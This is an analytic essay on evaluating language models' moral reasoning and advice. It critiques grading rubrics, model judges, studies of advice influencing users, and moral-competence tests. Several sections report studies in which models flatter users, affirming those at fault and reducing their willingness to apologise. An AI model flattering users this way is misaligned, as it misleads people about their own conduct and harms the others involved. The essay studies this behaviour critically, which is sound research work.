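Chiu and colleagues publish one rubric in full, for a dilemma on a Himalayan expedition. A climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the team leader must choose between turning back and pressing on for medical research. The rubric has 18 positive criteria with a total weight of 45, and two negative ones with a weight of −3 each. One of the negative criteria is recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya, a physiologist. An answer that made this recommendation but lost no other points would score 48/51, or 94 out of 100, even though a weight of −3 is meant for errors that make an answer harmful or deeply unethical. Because the points are added up, a thorough answer can score well despite terrible advice. Evaluators can prevent this by failing any answer that meets a −3 criterion.

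The rubric is also limited to the considerations its writers thought of. It gives credit for considering grant funding, the researchers' reputations and Maya's wishes, but not for asking what Alex wants or whether someone who is already confused can agree to the risk. Most of its criteria are about what an answer mentions, so an answer could meet nearly all of them without weighing the considerations sensibly. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the rubrics don't test answers for logical fallacies or for coherence with their main argument.

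Chiu and colleagues tested whether the rubrics favour one verdict. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned verdict, and another group argued for the opposite one. The two groups' average scores were almost the same (0.53 and 0.55, p = 0.56). But comparing averages can miss this bias. Even if every rubric strongly favoured one side, random assignment would put each group on the favoured side about half the time, so the averages would still be close. Measuring the size of the gap between the two scores within each dilemma would be a better test. Experts also wrote low- and medium-quality reasoning, and the rubrics distinguished the three levels.

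Zhu and Lazar found a different problem in the wording. They paired the philosophers' criteria with model-written criteria that made the same or a closely related point, and scored the same answer against both. Over 5,181 pairs, answers met the philosophers' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4%. The philosophers had often added a condition, such as requiring an answer to identify a consideration and also explain how it affected the conclusion. If the second criterion for the café letter required an answer to explain "honestly and fully" why the promise does not prevail, the dry answer might well fail it and drop from 50 to 25.

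Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against the benchmark's own rule that criteria should fit most good answers. GPT-5.4 proposed changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and together the two models rewrote 44% of the criteria. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that flaws in the rubrics had made the models look worse at moral reasoning than they are.

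The increase may also mean that the test became too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the new version, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and only about a point behind Claude Opus 4.6. Either these models are almost equally good at moral analysis, or the new criteria no longer capture the differences between them. Scoring the experts' low-, medium- and high-quality texts with the rewritten rubrics would help decide between these explanations. Smaller gaps between the three levels would show that the rewriting had removed useful demands along with unfair ones. Having people rewrite the rubrics would also help, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models being scored.

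Who writes the rubric also affects its content. Zhu and Lazar compared the philosophers' and models' rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, choosing those where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. They still counted 5,748 points found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the philosophers'. But nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or linking the reasoning to the conclusion, and could apply to almost any case. The philosophers had more of the points about effects on someone's career or reputation, and about general duties. A rubric written by a model might therefore reward an answer more for sounding like careful analysis than for noticing what is at stake for the people involved.

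### Checking a model judge against people

Scoring one answer against a typical rubric takes about 23 decisions, so researchers usually leave these to a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. Chiu and colleagues give the judge an answer and one criterion at a time, and it returns yes or no. Before relying on a judge, they compared several candidates with human experts. Two experts independently marked which criteria three models' answers had met on 100 dilemmas, and agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.75). The researchers then picked one expert's mark at random for each of 7,176 decisions and measured how well each candidate reproduced those marks.

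The researchers scored each candidate judge by F1, which is high when the judge's "met" decisions are usually right and it misses few criteria that were met. They averaged the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" on each of five subsets of the data, such as the answers by one model. Each candidate's final score was its lowest across the subsets, which is a conservative measure. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best with 77.5 out of 100. They chose GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that scored 76.3 and cost $1.91 to run on the test, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5.

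The two experts agreed with each other more than this judge agreed with them. If "met" and "not met" were equally common, a kappa of 0.75 would mean the experts gave the same mark 87.5% of the time. An F1 score of 76.3 would correspond to about 76% agreement, or a kappa of roughly 0.53. The true gap is probably smaller, since the judge's F1 score comes from the subset where it did worst.

Errors of this kind shrink the differences between models even if the judge treats all of them alike. If two models really meet 60% and 70% of the criteria, and the judge is wrong 24% of the time in each direction, the first model's measured score is 0.76 × 60 + 0.24 × 40 = 55.2 and the second's is 0.76 × 70 + 0.24 × 30 = 60.4. The measured gap is 5.2 points, about half the real gap of 10. If the judge also tends to miss points that an answer implies without stating, the scores will favour models that spell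 everything out.

A judge might also favour its own answers. In Zhu and Lazar's results, GPT-oss-120b gave its own answers 70.2 under the original rubrics, close to the 70.9 average for the 13 other models. This is mildly reassuring, though nobody knows what score a neutral judge would have given those answers.

The validation also covers only part of what a team might want from a judge. Deciding whether an answer mentions Alex's safety mostly requires careful reading, and the experts did it consistently, with a kappa of 0.75. Their agreement doesn't establish that a model can decide which considerations belong in the rubric, or that two experts would have written the same rubric. A team that wants a judge to score overall moral quality needs to check those scores separately against human scores for moral quality, using the kind of letters it plans to evaluate.

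### Several judges at once

Using a panel of models as judges can stop one judge's quirks from deciding the result. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, in which Benedict Brady tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 100 dilemmas. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided by majority vote whether each response leaned towards duties or outcomes. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a duty, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. These results describe each model's leanings, and neither leaning makes a model a better adviser in general.

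All three judges came from companies whose models were in the test. Majority voting prevented Opus 4.7 from determining its own dutifulness rating alone, but it helps less if the judges make the same errors. Three judges who are each right 90% of the time reach a correct majority about 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but only about 94% of the time if half of each judge's errors are on responses that mislead all three. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so some shared errors are likely. A comparison with human ratings would reveal them, but The Decoder doesn't give one.

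Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, used a much larger panel. They asked 20 models how acceptable people in various countries find things like divorce or cheating on taxes, and compared the answers with two international surveys. Each model also wrote out its reasoning, and the 19 others marked it as valid or invalid. The judges agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa 0.67). They approved 94% of the reasoning from GPT-4o and 69% of the reasoning from Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

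Agreement among models still needs to be checked against outside data. Models whose reasoning the others approved of more often also tended to match the World Values Survey better (r = 0.74). For the Pew Research Center survey, the correlation was 0.39 and not significant. With only 20 models, both estimates are imprecise (95% intervals of about 0.44 to 0.89 and −0.06 to 0.71), so the two correlations may not differ.

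Peer approval does not always indicate accuracy. OpenAI's o1-mini matched the World Values Survey worst of all 20 models, but the others still approved 76% of its reasoning. An argument can be coherent even if it starts from a false picture of what people in a country believe. Mohammadi and colleagues sensibly based the main scores on the surveys and used the peer reviews only for quality control and for examining disagreements. Even the main scores measure only how well a model describes people's moral opinions.

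### Judges that mix up kinds of good

In many evaluations, a judge separately scores qualities such as clarity, helpfulness and moral soundness. These scores are useful only if the judge can distinguish the qualities from one another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models can distinguish between moral goodness, good grammar and monetary value.

One study took 17 sentences about acts that ranged from very wrong to very good, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. One group of people rated the 68 sentences for morality, and another rated them for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), as they should have been. In several open models, the two ratings were clearly related, including Qwen2.5 7B (r = 0.46) and Gemma 3 27B (r = 0.40).

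These models' moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly and hardly changed with the grammar, but their grammar ratings depended partly on the morality of the act. On a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 for grammar to a correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about using retirement savings to pay for clean water projects. Cho and colleagues also added a watch or a clock to the background of each scene and asked for its economic value. Some models rated the object lower when the act was morally wrong.

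To look for the cause, the researchers identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponded to moral goodness, then reversed it while the models made their ratings. The correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its grammar ratings also improved, so moral information had apparently been interfering with both kinds of rating.

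Large closed models did not show this confusion in their ratings, but some smaller ones, including GPT-5.4 nano, did when rating economic value. The choice of judge therefore matters, especially for teams that use small or open models to save money. Such a judge might give clear prose a low score for clarity because the advice was objectionable, or give a muddled reply a high score because it was well-meant. The study gives no reason to expect the reverse error, in which the judge rates advice as morally worse because of bad spelling.

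The study used single sentences, so a team should test its own judge on advice. It could write pairs of replies to the café letter that match in length, structure and plainness. One reply in each pair would suggest giving Daniel a deadline, and the other would suggest asking him for a share of the profits in return for silence. The team would ask people and the judge to score only how clear each reply is. If people rate the two replies equally clear but the judge gives the blackmail reply a lower score, the judge's clarity score contains a moral judgment, and adding it to a separate score for moral quality would count that judgment twice.

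## Checking what the advice does to the people who receive it

A philosopher or a model judge can score both café answers without any information about whether the writer told her sister. To find out how advice affects people, researchers have to follow up with those who asked for it.

Bystanders with no stake in the letter or the reply read both and rate the advice, as in the blind comparisons with columnists. Recipients rate the advice they got about their own problem, usually in a questionnaire straight after the conversation. The effect on recipients is the difference between what they do or think after the advice and what they would have done or thought without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers randomly assign people to different advice, or to none, and compare the groups.

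These measures can easily give different results. A bystander might give the warm café answer a 6 because it includes a plan. The writer might give it a 3 because she knows that Daniel is abroad and won't pick up the phone. And if she had already decided to tell her sister, the advice may have had no effect on her choice, whatever rating anyone gave it.

Researchers also have to choose which effect to measure. Changes in judgment are the easiest to record, followed by stated intentions. Actions and their consequences are much harder to record, so most studies don't measure them.

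### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested ChatGPT two weeks after its release. They asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against, and they kept three answers of each kind.

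Each participant read one answer and then judged either the original trolley problem or the footbridge version. Some participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, while the others read that it came from a moral advisor. The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas, whichever source participants were given. In the footbridge version, the majority view changed with the advice.

The researchers then asked participants what they would have thought without the advice. 80% said they would have made the same judgment, but they estimated that only 67% of other people would have. Because the advice was assigned at random, these imagined judgments should have been about the same in every group. Instead, they differed according to the advice, in most cases about as much as the real judgments did. Asking users whether a chatbot influenced them is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

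The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this filter in advance, but it could exaggerate the influence. Suppose 100 people in each group skim the text, half of them favour the sacrifice, and all of them guess that the advice matched their own opinion. Only the 50 supporters would pass the check in the group advised to make the sacrifice, and only the 50 opponents in the group advised against it. Everyone left in the analysis would agree with the advice, even though it had influenced none of them. Comparing all 1,851 would avoid this problem.

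### Persuasion without trust

Landes and colleagues found a similar influence without that filter, on dilemmas closer to ordinary life. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who would pay $300. In their first experiment, 189 people in the UK read advice from GPT-4o on six such dilemmas and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the adviser as more reliable when the advice was labelled as coming from a human philosopher, but the label had no detectable effect on how much the advice influenced them.

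A second experiment, with 490 people, varied the quality of the adviser's earlier advice. Participants first asked a chatbot their own questions and received either useful or useless replies. When one user complained about teammates who did no work, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance sessions. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's advice 38.0 and the useless version's −33.4. Both versions then gave the same advice on a dilemma that participants had already judged, and the researchers found no evidence that the bad record made the advice less persuasive.

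In the third experiment, 663 people read a recommendation to take the selfish option. It came with good reasons, no reasons beyond a restatement of the problem, or absurd reasons about sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. Good reasons shifted judgments no more than a bare recommendation did. Across those two groups, the average judgment fell from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from −50 to 50, where positive numbers are altruistic. The absurd reasons instead made judgments about 7 points more altruistic. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that advice influenced people whether or not it came with an argument.

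Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if nothing in it looks obviously wrong. No group in the third experiment answered twice without advice, so some of the change could come from answering again, but this wouldn't explain why absurd reasons pushed people the other way. The results count against treating influence as a sign of good advice. Participants rated the adviser highest when it gave good reasons, so they noticed a difference in quality that had no detectable effect on their judgments.

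### A donation with real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* gave participants a decision that, unlike judging an imaginary laptop sale, could cost them money. They entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others didn't discuss it. The final sample was 572 people, about 150 of whom served as advisers.

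| | Model adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Trustworthy (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Convincing | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Sycophantic (1–7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| 95% interval for the donation | £21.9–29.7 | £24.5–32.2 | £26.2–34.5 |

The gaps in the ratings are large and statistically significant, but none of the differences in donations is. The donations give no sign that the model influenced the decision far more than the human advisers did, although a reader who saw only the ratings would expect that.

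These results don't show that the advice had no effect, however. Based on the published figures, the 95% interval for the difference in average donations runs from the model's group giving about £10 less than the no-advice group to giving £1 more. A £10 drop would be a third of the average donation. The researchers also report a Bayes factor of 2.37, meaning the data are about 2.4 times as likely if there is no difference as under the range of differences they considered plausible. They call evidence of this strength weak. Donations varied so much that a study would need nearly 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of £3.

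The model and the human advisers also recommended similar amounts, averaging £36.7 and £35.9 respectively when they named a figure. Similar recommendations will probably produce similar donations, even if people follow them closely. But when asked directly for a decision, the model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so it seems to have adjusted its advice to the people it was advising. A team that tested only the model's own decisions would have expected it to recommend much larger donations.

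An average can also hide changes in opposite directions, which sycophancy would tend to produce. Suppose half the participants intend to give £10 and half £50, and a flattering adviser encourages each half to go further. If they end up giving £0 and £60, everybody has changed their decision, but the average is still £30. To detect this, researchers need to ask everyone for an initial preference, including people who get no advice, but the experiment asked only those who were about to chat.

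Advice can change behaviour when it pushes in one direction. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested how AI-generated and human-written advice affects honesty. According to the donation researchers' summary, advice that promoted dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a person. The donation result is therefore best understood as a finding about open-ended advice on a modest sum.

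### Telling users they were right

In the chats about malaria donations, 87% of the model advisers affirmed what the participant planned to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. People also ask chatbots about conflicts in which they may be at fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models take the user's side in such conflicts and how this affects the user.

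The paper tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on three sets of questions. On 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole" where the forum had blamed the poster, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. On 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they affirmed the user 47% of the time. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher.

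The headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", appears to be a gap in percentage points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. It can't be an ordinary percentage increase on the forum posts, where the human rate was zero. That rate was zero because the sample included only posts where the crowd had blamed the poster, though individual commenters would sometimes have sided with the poster. The rates also exclude answers that neither affirmed nor criticised the user, which left a median of 885 out of 3,027 answers per model on general advice.

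The donation researchers object that Reddit is a poor baseline because its users like to argue. In a *Science* reply to Shaoshuai Meng's letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, but say the result held when they used online crowd workers instead. Nobody yet knows how a friend of the user would compare. The models were still much more agreeable in the donation chats, which avoid the Reddit problem. This supports the direction of the finding, though perhaps not its size.

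Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom the forum had blamed, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a model that the researchers had set up to be either affirming or critical. The table shows how answers on 1–7 scales differed between the affirming and critical versions:

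| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants who received affirming replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the replies as better and were more likely to want to return to the same adviser. In the two experiments without source labels, they also trusted the model more. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the affirming condition.

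The experiments had no comparison group that received either no advice or a neutral reply, so they can't show whether the affirming version made people less willing to apologise or the critical version made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In the third experiment, which used real conflicts, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The results from the imagined conflicts are better evidence of moral harm, provided the forum's verdicts were sound.

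### What user ratings can still show

If people rate a reply more highly because it takes their side, choosing between two models by user ratings can favour the one whose users are less willing to admit a fault. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, taking the user's side raised quality ratings by about half a point to a full point, so flattery could account for all of a 0.3-point lead in user ratings.

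Users may not notice the flattery either. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the pretense seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. This sounds like analysis, and some participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described affirming models as objective or fair. Affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

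Developers can make the problem worse by training models on the answers people prefer. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which measures flattery in models' personal advice, found that datasets of such preferences also reward sycophancy. Higher ratings for one version of a model could then lead to more flattery in the next.

There is also evidence that users can dislike flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including some with moral trade-offs, such as how much money to share. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat. The researchers defined polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions:

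polarisation = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

The ordinary model was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Even so, chatting with it reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat, apparently because it also gave people useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, it made people slightly more accurate. The more sycophantic version did not reduce polarisation or significantly increase it. Users found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary model.

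This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because they compared approval with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal amount of agreement with an exaggerated one. People seem to prefer approval to criticism but tire of a chatbot that agrees with everything. User ratings would probably reveal a model that flatters far more than its competitors, but not a level of flattery that all of them share. The economic tasks also involve less pride than a quarrel with a sister, so chatting may help less in personal conflicts.

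The donation experiment provides weaker support for ratings. Among people advised by the model, the correlation between how sycophantic they found it and how highly they rated its advice was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in those ratings. But most of the model advisers had affirmed the user, and a correlation is usually low when one of the two variables hardly varies.

Recipients also know things that outside raters don't. Only the café writer can say whether the reply misread her promise, whether she understood the plan, or whether she could face carrying it out. These are much better questions for her than "Was this good moral advice?", especially a minute after she has read that she did nothing wrong.

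### A follow-up study

A team could test the effects of advice by recruiting people with a real moral decision still to make, excluding anyone in danger or in urgent need of help. It would randomly assign them to talk to a model, talk to a person, or write about the problem alone for the same amount of time. The writing group is a useful comparison because some of the benefit of a conversation may come from stopping to think.

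| When | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Before the advice | Which way the person leans between two named courses, from 0 to 100, and why |
| Straight after | The same questions again, plus a rating of the advice from those who received any |
| Two weeks later | What the person did |
| Three months later | Regret, current reasons, and how things turned out for the others involved |

The team has to preregister its main outcome and what would count as an improvement. An increase in apologies is a good result only if the people apologising owed one. Before random assignment, independent reviewers could therefore read each person's first account and record whether an apology would be reasonable. The main outcome could be the share of people who apologised within two weeks, counting only those for whom the reviewers judged an apology reasonable. If the true shares were 50% in one group and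 60% in the other, the team would need about 390 of these people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 490 if a fifth of them dropped out.

The human advisers need the same instructions as the model and a reason to make an effort. In the donation experiment, they wrote an average of 64.5 words per conversation, while the model wrote 525. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) gave GPT-4 and the human advisers comparable instructions and, to motivate the humans, told them that some of their texts would reach a real decision-maker. A fourth group could ask a friend of their choice.

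The team can't stop people in the no-advice group from asking a friend or another chatbot for advice over the next two weeks. It should ask participants whether they did, but still analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to. Moving people between groups afterwards would undo the random assignment, because those who seek advice probably differ from those who don't.

The later checks matter because people can follow advice without benefiting from it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and then reported following its advice on matters such as health and relationships. According to the study's title, the advice did not improve their well-being.

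To measure regret, the team should at least ask the café writer whether she is unhappy with the outcome and, separately, whether she now thinks her decision was wrong. If she tells her sister and loses Daniel's friendship, she may wish it had gone differently and still think she was right to speak. The team should also ask the sister, if both women agree, because a writer who kept quiet might feel no regret while her sister loses her savings.

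To see whether people's reasons changed, the team would ask them at three months to explain their decision again, without showing them the advice. Coders who don't know which group each person was in would compare this explanation with the first one and note any new considerations, such as the sister's right to know what she is risking. They would also note when someone can say only that the chatbot recommended the decision. If people who wrote about the problem on their own gave the same new reasons, the team could not attribute those reasons to the advice.

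People who regret what they did may be less willing to answer a follow-up. If 85% of the group advised by the model reply at three months but only 65% of the no-advice group do, a difference in regret may reflect who replied. The team should report each group's response rate and check whether its conclusion would hold if most of the people who didn't reply had regretted their decision.

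## Testing whether high ratings reflect moral reasoning

People sometimes treat good blind ratings as evidence that a language model can reason about right and wrong. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Raters find the model's moral answers at least as good as a human's.
2. Good moral answers require moral reasoning.
3. So the model reasons morally at about a human level.

The first premise holds for most of the comparisons researchers have run, but some used easy material, as Aharoni and colleagues suspect theirs did. A model whose answers about armed robbery are rated above people's might be rated below them on a more complex topic.

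The argument also assumes that raters can tell good moral answers from bad ones, since its first premise is about answers that raters find good and its second is about answers that are good. This assumption is only partly true, because raters also respond to polish and to being told they were right.

The second premise is false as it stands. Someone could answer the café letter very well by copying a columnist's reply to a similar one. Daniel Kilov and colleagues draw an analogy with arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so it would not be competent at mathematics.

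A good result is weak evidence of moral reasoning if a model that only imitates moral writing would probably get it too. Suppose a model is equally likely to weigh moral considerations or only imitate what people write about them. If a model that weighs them would match a columnist's ratings 80% of the time, and an imitator would do so 70% of the time, a match raises the probability of reasoning from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%. If an imitator would match the columnist only 10% of the time, a match would raise it to 89%. Nobody knows the real figures, but developers build these models by fitting them to human writing, so even a pure imitator would probably write replies that people like. Better evidence would come from tests that an imitator would probably fail.

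Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more optimistic. It says that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that the best way to see this is to give any moral problem to a highly capable model with reasoning turned on. Moral reasoning is harder to imitate in a long conversation than in a single reply, because the user can object or change the facts. But the user is the only judge of that conversation, and is as easily impressed by fluent prose as any other rater.

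### Objections to the Moral Turing Test

In "Against the moral Turing test" (2016), Arnold and Scheutz argued that moral tests for robots and other autonomous systems should not be based on imitation at all. They objected that a machine can pass the Moral Turing Test by deceiving the judge. It can also pass with inadequate reasoning, because the judge sees only what it says or does, and it can pass while behaving worse than it is capable of behaving, because it only has to resemble a person.

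The comparative version, which a machine can pass by being better than a human, partly fixes the third weakness but not the second. A judge who prefers the warm reply to the café letter still doesn't learn how its writer arrived at "tell her".

Arnold and Scheutz wanted to replace the test with verification. Designers would build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and use to reliably predict how the system will behave. This is a reasonable demand of a robot that follows written rules. It is much harder to meet with a language model, because nobody writes its rules, and the same process that produces its verdicts also produces the reasons it gives for them. Researchers can still check from outside whether the verdicts change in the way the stated reasons imply.

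*Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* reports that Arnold and Scheutz also consider autonomy necessary for morality. This requirement is a stronger objection to calling a chatbot a moral agent than to calling it a good adviser.

Thomas and Hussain raise a different objection, that calling an act good is not the same as performing one. In their view, both the original test and the revised version, with its descriptions of actions, test the wrong ability because neither requires the machine to act.

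This objection is strong against a household robot but weaker against an adviser, because advice is itself talk. When a model advises the café writer to ring Daniel tonight, that advice is the behaviour being evaluated, so the test leaves out no further action.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Talking about moral values in general is different from advising a particular person, even though both are talk. A model might agree on a questionnaire that loyalty matters a great deal and then tell every user to report their friends. Researchers who score models on such questionnaires need to know whether the scores predict the advice models give.

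### Do questionnaire scores predict advice?

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists had developed to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. For moral values, they used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items, such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." It gives separate scores for care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity.

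The researchers then asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, each linked to one of the five values. They took the dilemmas about care, fairness and loyalty from an existing dataset, and used GPT-4o to turn posts from Reddit advice forums into dilemmas about authority and purity. They had already decided which course of action served the value in each dilemma. GPT-4o labelled which course the advice favoured, and its labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 answers. A model's advice score for a value was the share of dilemmas in which its advice served that value.

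If the questionnaire worked, the models that scored highest on authority would most often advise people to defer to their boss. Jung and colleagues found only weak positive or negative correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour. For sexism and racism, some of the models with the best questionnaire scores behaved worst, for instance when writing reference letters for women. Yet scores on different questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores too (a rank correlation of 0.47). So a model's answers can form a humanlike pattern across questionnaires and still predict its behaviour poorly.

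The evidence about moral advice is weaker than this summary suggests. The researchers had to leave out one model that didn't follow the instructions, so each correlation is based on 16 models. With so few models, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

How the researchers linked actions to values is also disputable. In one dilemma, John's dog has seriously injured a neighbour's child, and putting the dog down counts as the caring choice. In another, an employee's colleague is underperforming, and reporting the colleague to the manager counts as loyalty to the group. A model that scored high on care and advised sparing the dog, or scored high on loyalty and advised against reporting the colleague, would look inconsistent, though many people would say it had applied its values correctly. The researchers could test for this by giving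 people both the questionnaire and the dilemmas. If people's questionnaire scores didn't predict their advice either, the dilemmas would probably be at fault.

The researchers did collect human answers for another part of the study, and these made the models' inconsistency look less serious. When the moral questionnaire's items were reworded, the models gave the same answers between 41% and 85% of the time. The 144 people who answered both wordings were inconsistent too, and most of the models were within the range that the researchers derived from their answers. But the models also kept only 40% to 72% of their answers when the order of the answer options was reversed, a change that should hardly affect people.

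The correlations were weak, so nobody should cite a model's questionnaire score as evidence about its advice. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that a questionnaire can predict which values a model's advice favours, not that the advice was good or that the model had reasoned its way to it.

### The Google DeepMind roadmap

In 2026, researchers from several universities and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind addressed the wider problem in a *Nature* paper, "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models". UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the paper and includes comments from its co-author Joshua May, a philosopher.

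The roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. May says that studies of how people rate AI advice have led many researchers to credit models with moral expertise, which nobody yet has tests for. He and his co-authors think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A model that has only learned good answers to familiar questions may fail on an unfamiliar one without any warning to users.

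The first challenge is to distinguish reasoning from imitation. Training data includes the standard test questions and commentary on them, so the roadmap calls for new questions that a model can't answer well by guessing what people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships. A model that relied on similarity to familiar cases might treat it as incest, although no relatives have had sex with each other.

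A correct answer to one such question would still be weak evidence, because the model might have guessed. Correct answers to many of them would be much harder to explain as repetition of what people have already said about a case. If the model identifies the right considerations in new cases and changes its verdict when those considerations change, it meets the roadmap's definition of competence, even if it learned to do this by imitating how people reason. The definition depends only on what the model responds to.

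The second challenge is that models can reverse their answers when a prompt changes slightly. Oh and Demberg showed this by changing the labels on two options, and the roadmap cites a case where models gave opposite answers to the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The roadmap recommends that evaluators run each scenario in many wordings and formats.

The third is that the morality of an act depends on several features of its context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but much less so when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap therefore proposes scenarios with replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not, so that evaluators can see which ones affect a model's answers.

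The last challenge is pluralism, the variation in moral norms between cultures and between areas of life. According to UAB Reporter, no clever test can solve it, and the authors suggest that a global initiative may have to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. They also argue that a model with many users should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments instead of just one. This makes testing harder, because a model that gives different advice in Texas and Tokyo might be either inconsistent or adapting correctly.

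May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The roadmap better supports the conclusion that nobody knows whether current systems have it, since most tests that can't establish competence can't rule it out either.

### Lay people, philosophers and cluttered cases

The two experiments in *Discerning What Matters* go some way towards what the roadmap proposes. The paper divides moral judgement into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, combining them into a conclusion, and saying what further information would help. A group of lay people and six models from 2024 and early 2025 did all five tasks. Other people then read pairs of answers without knowing the sources and chose the better one for each task.

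The first experiment used 12 cases from published datasets, with the relevant features already picked out, and 590 raters. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task. In the second experiment, the researchers started with 351 unpublished stories from ordinary life, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language from 30 of them, and asked a moral philosopher to select 12. These stories mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The researchers also added answers by professional philosophers, and 586 new raters made the comparisons.

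On identifying the relevant features, the models' strengths relative to the lay answers convert into these chances of winning a direct comparison:

| Model | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
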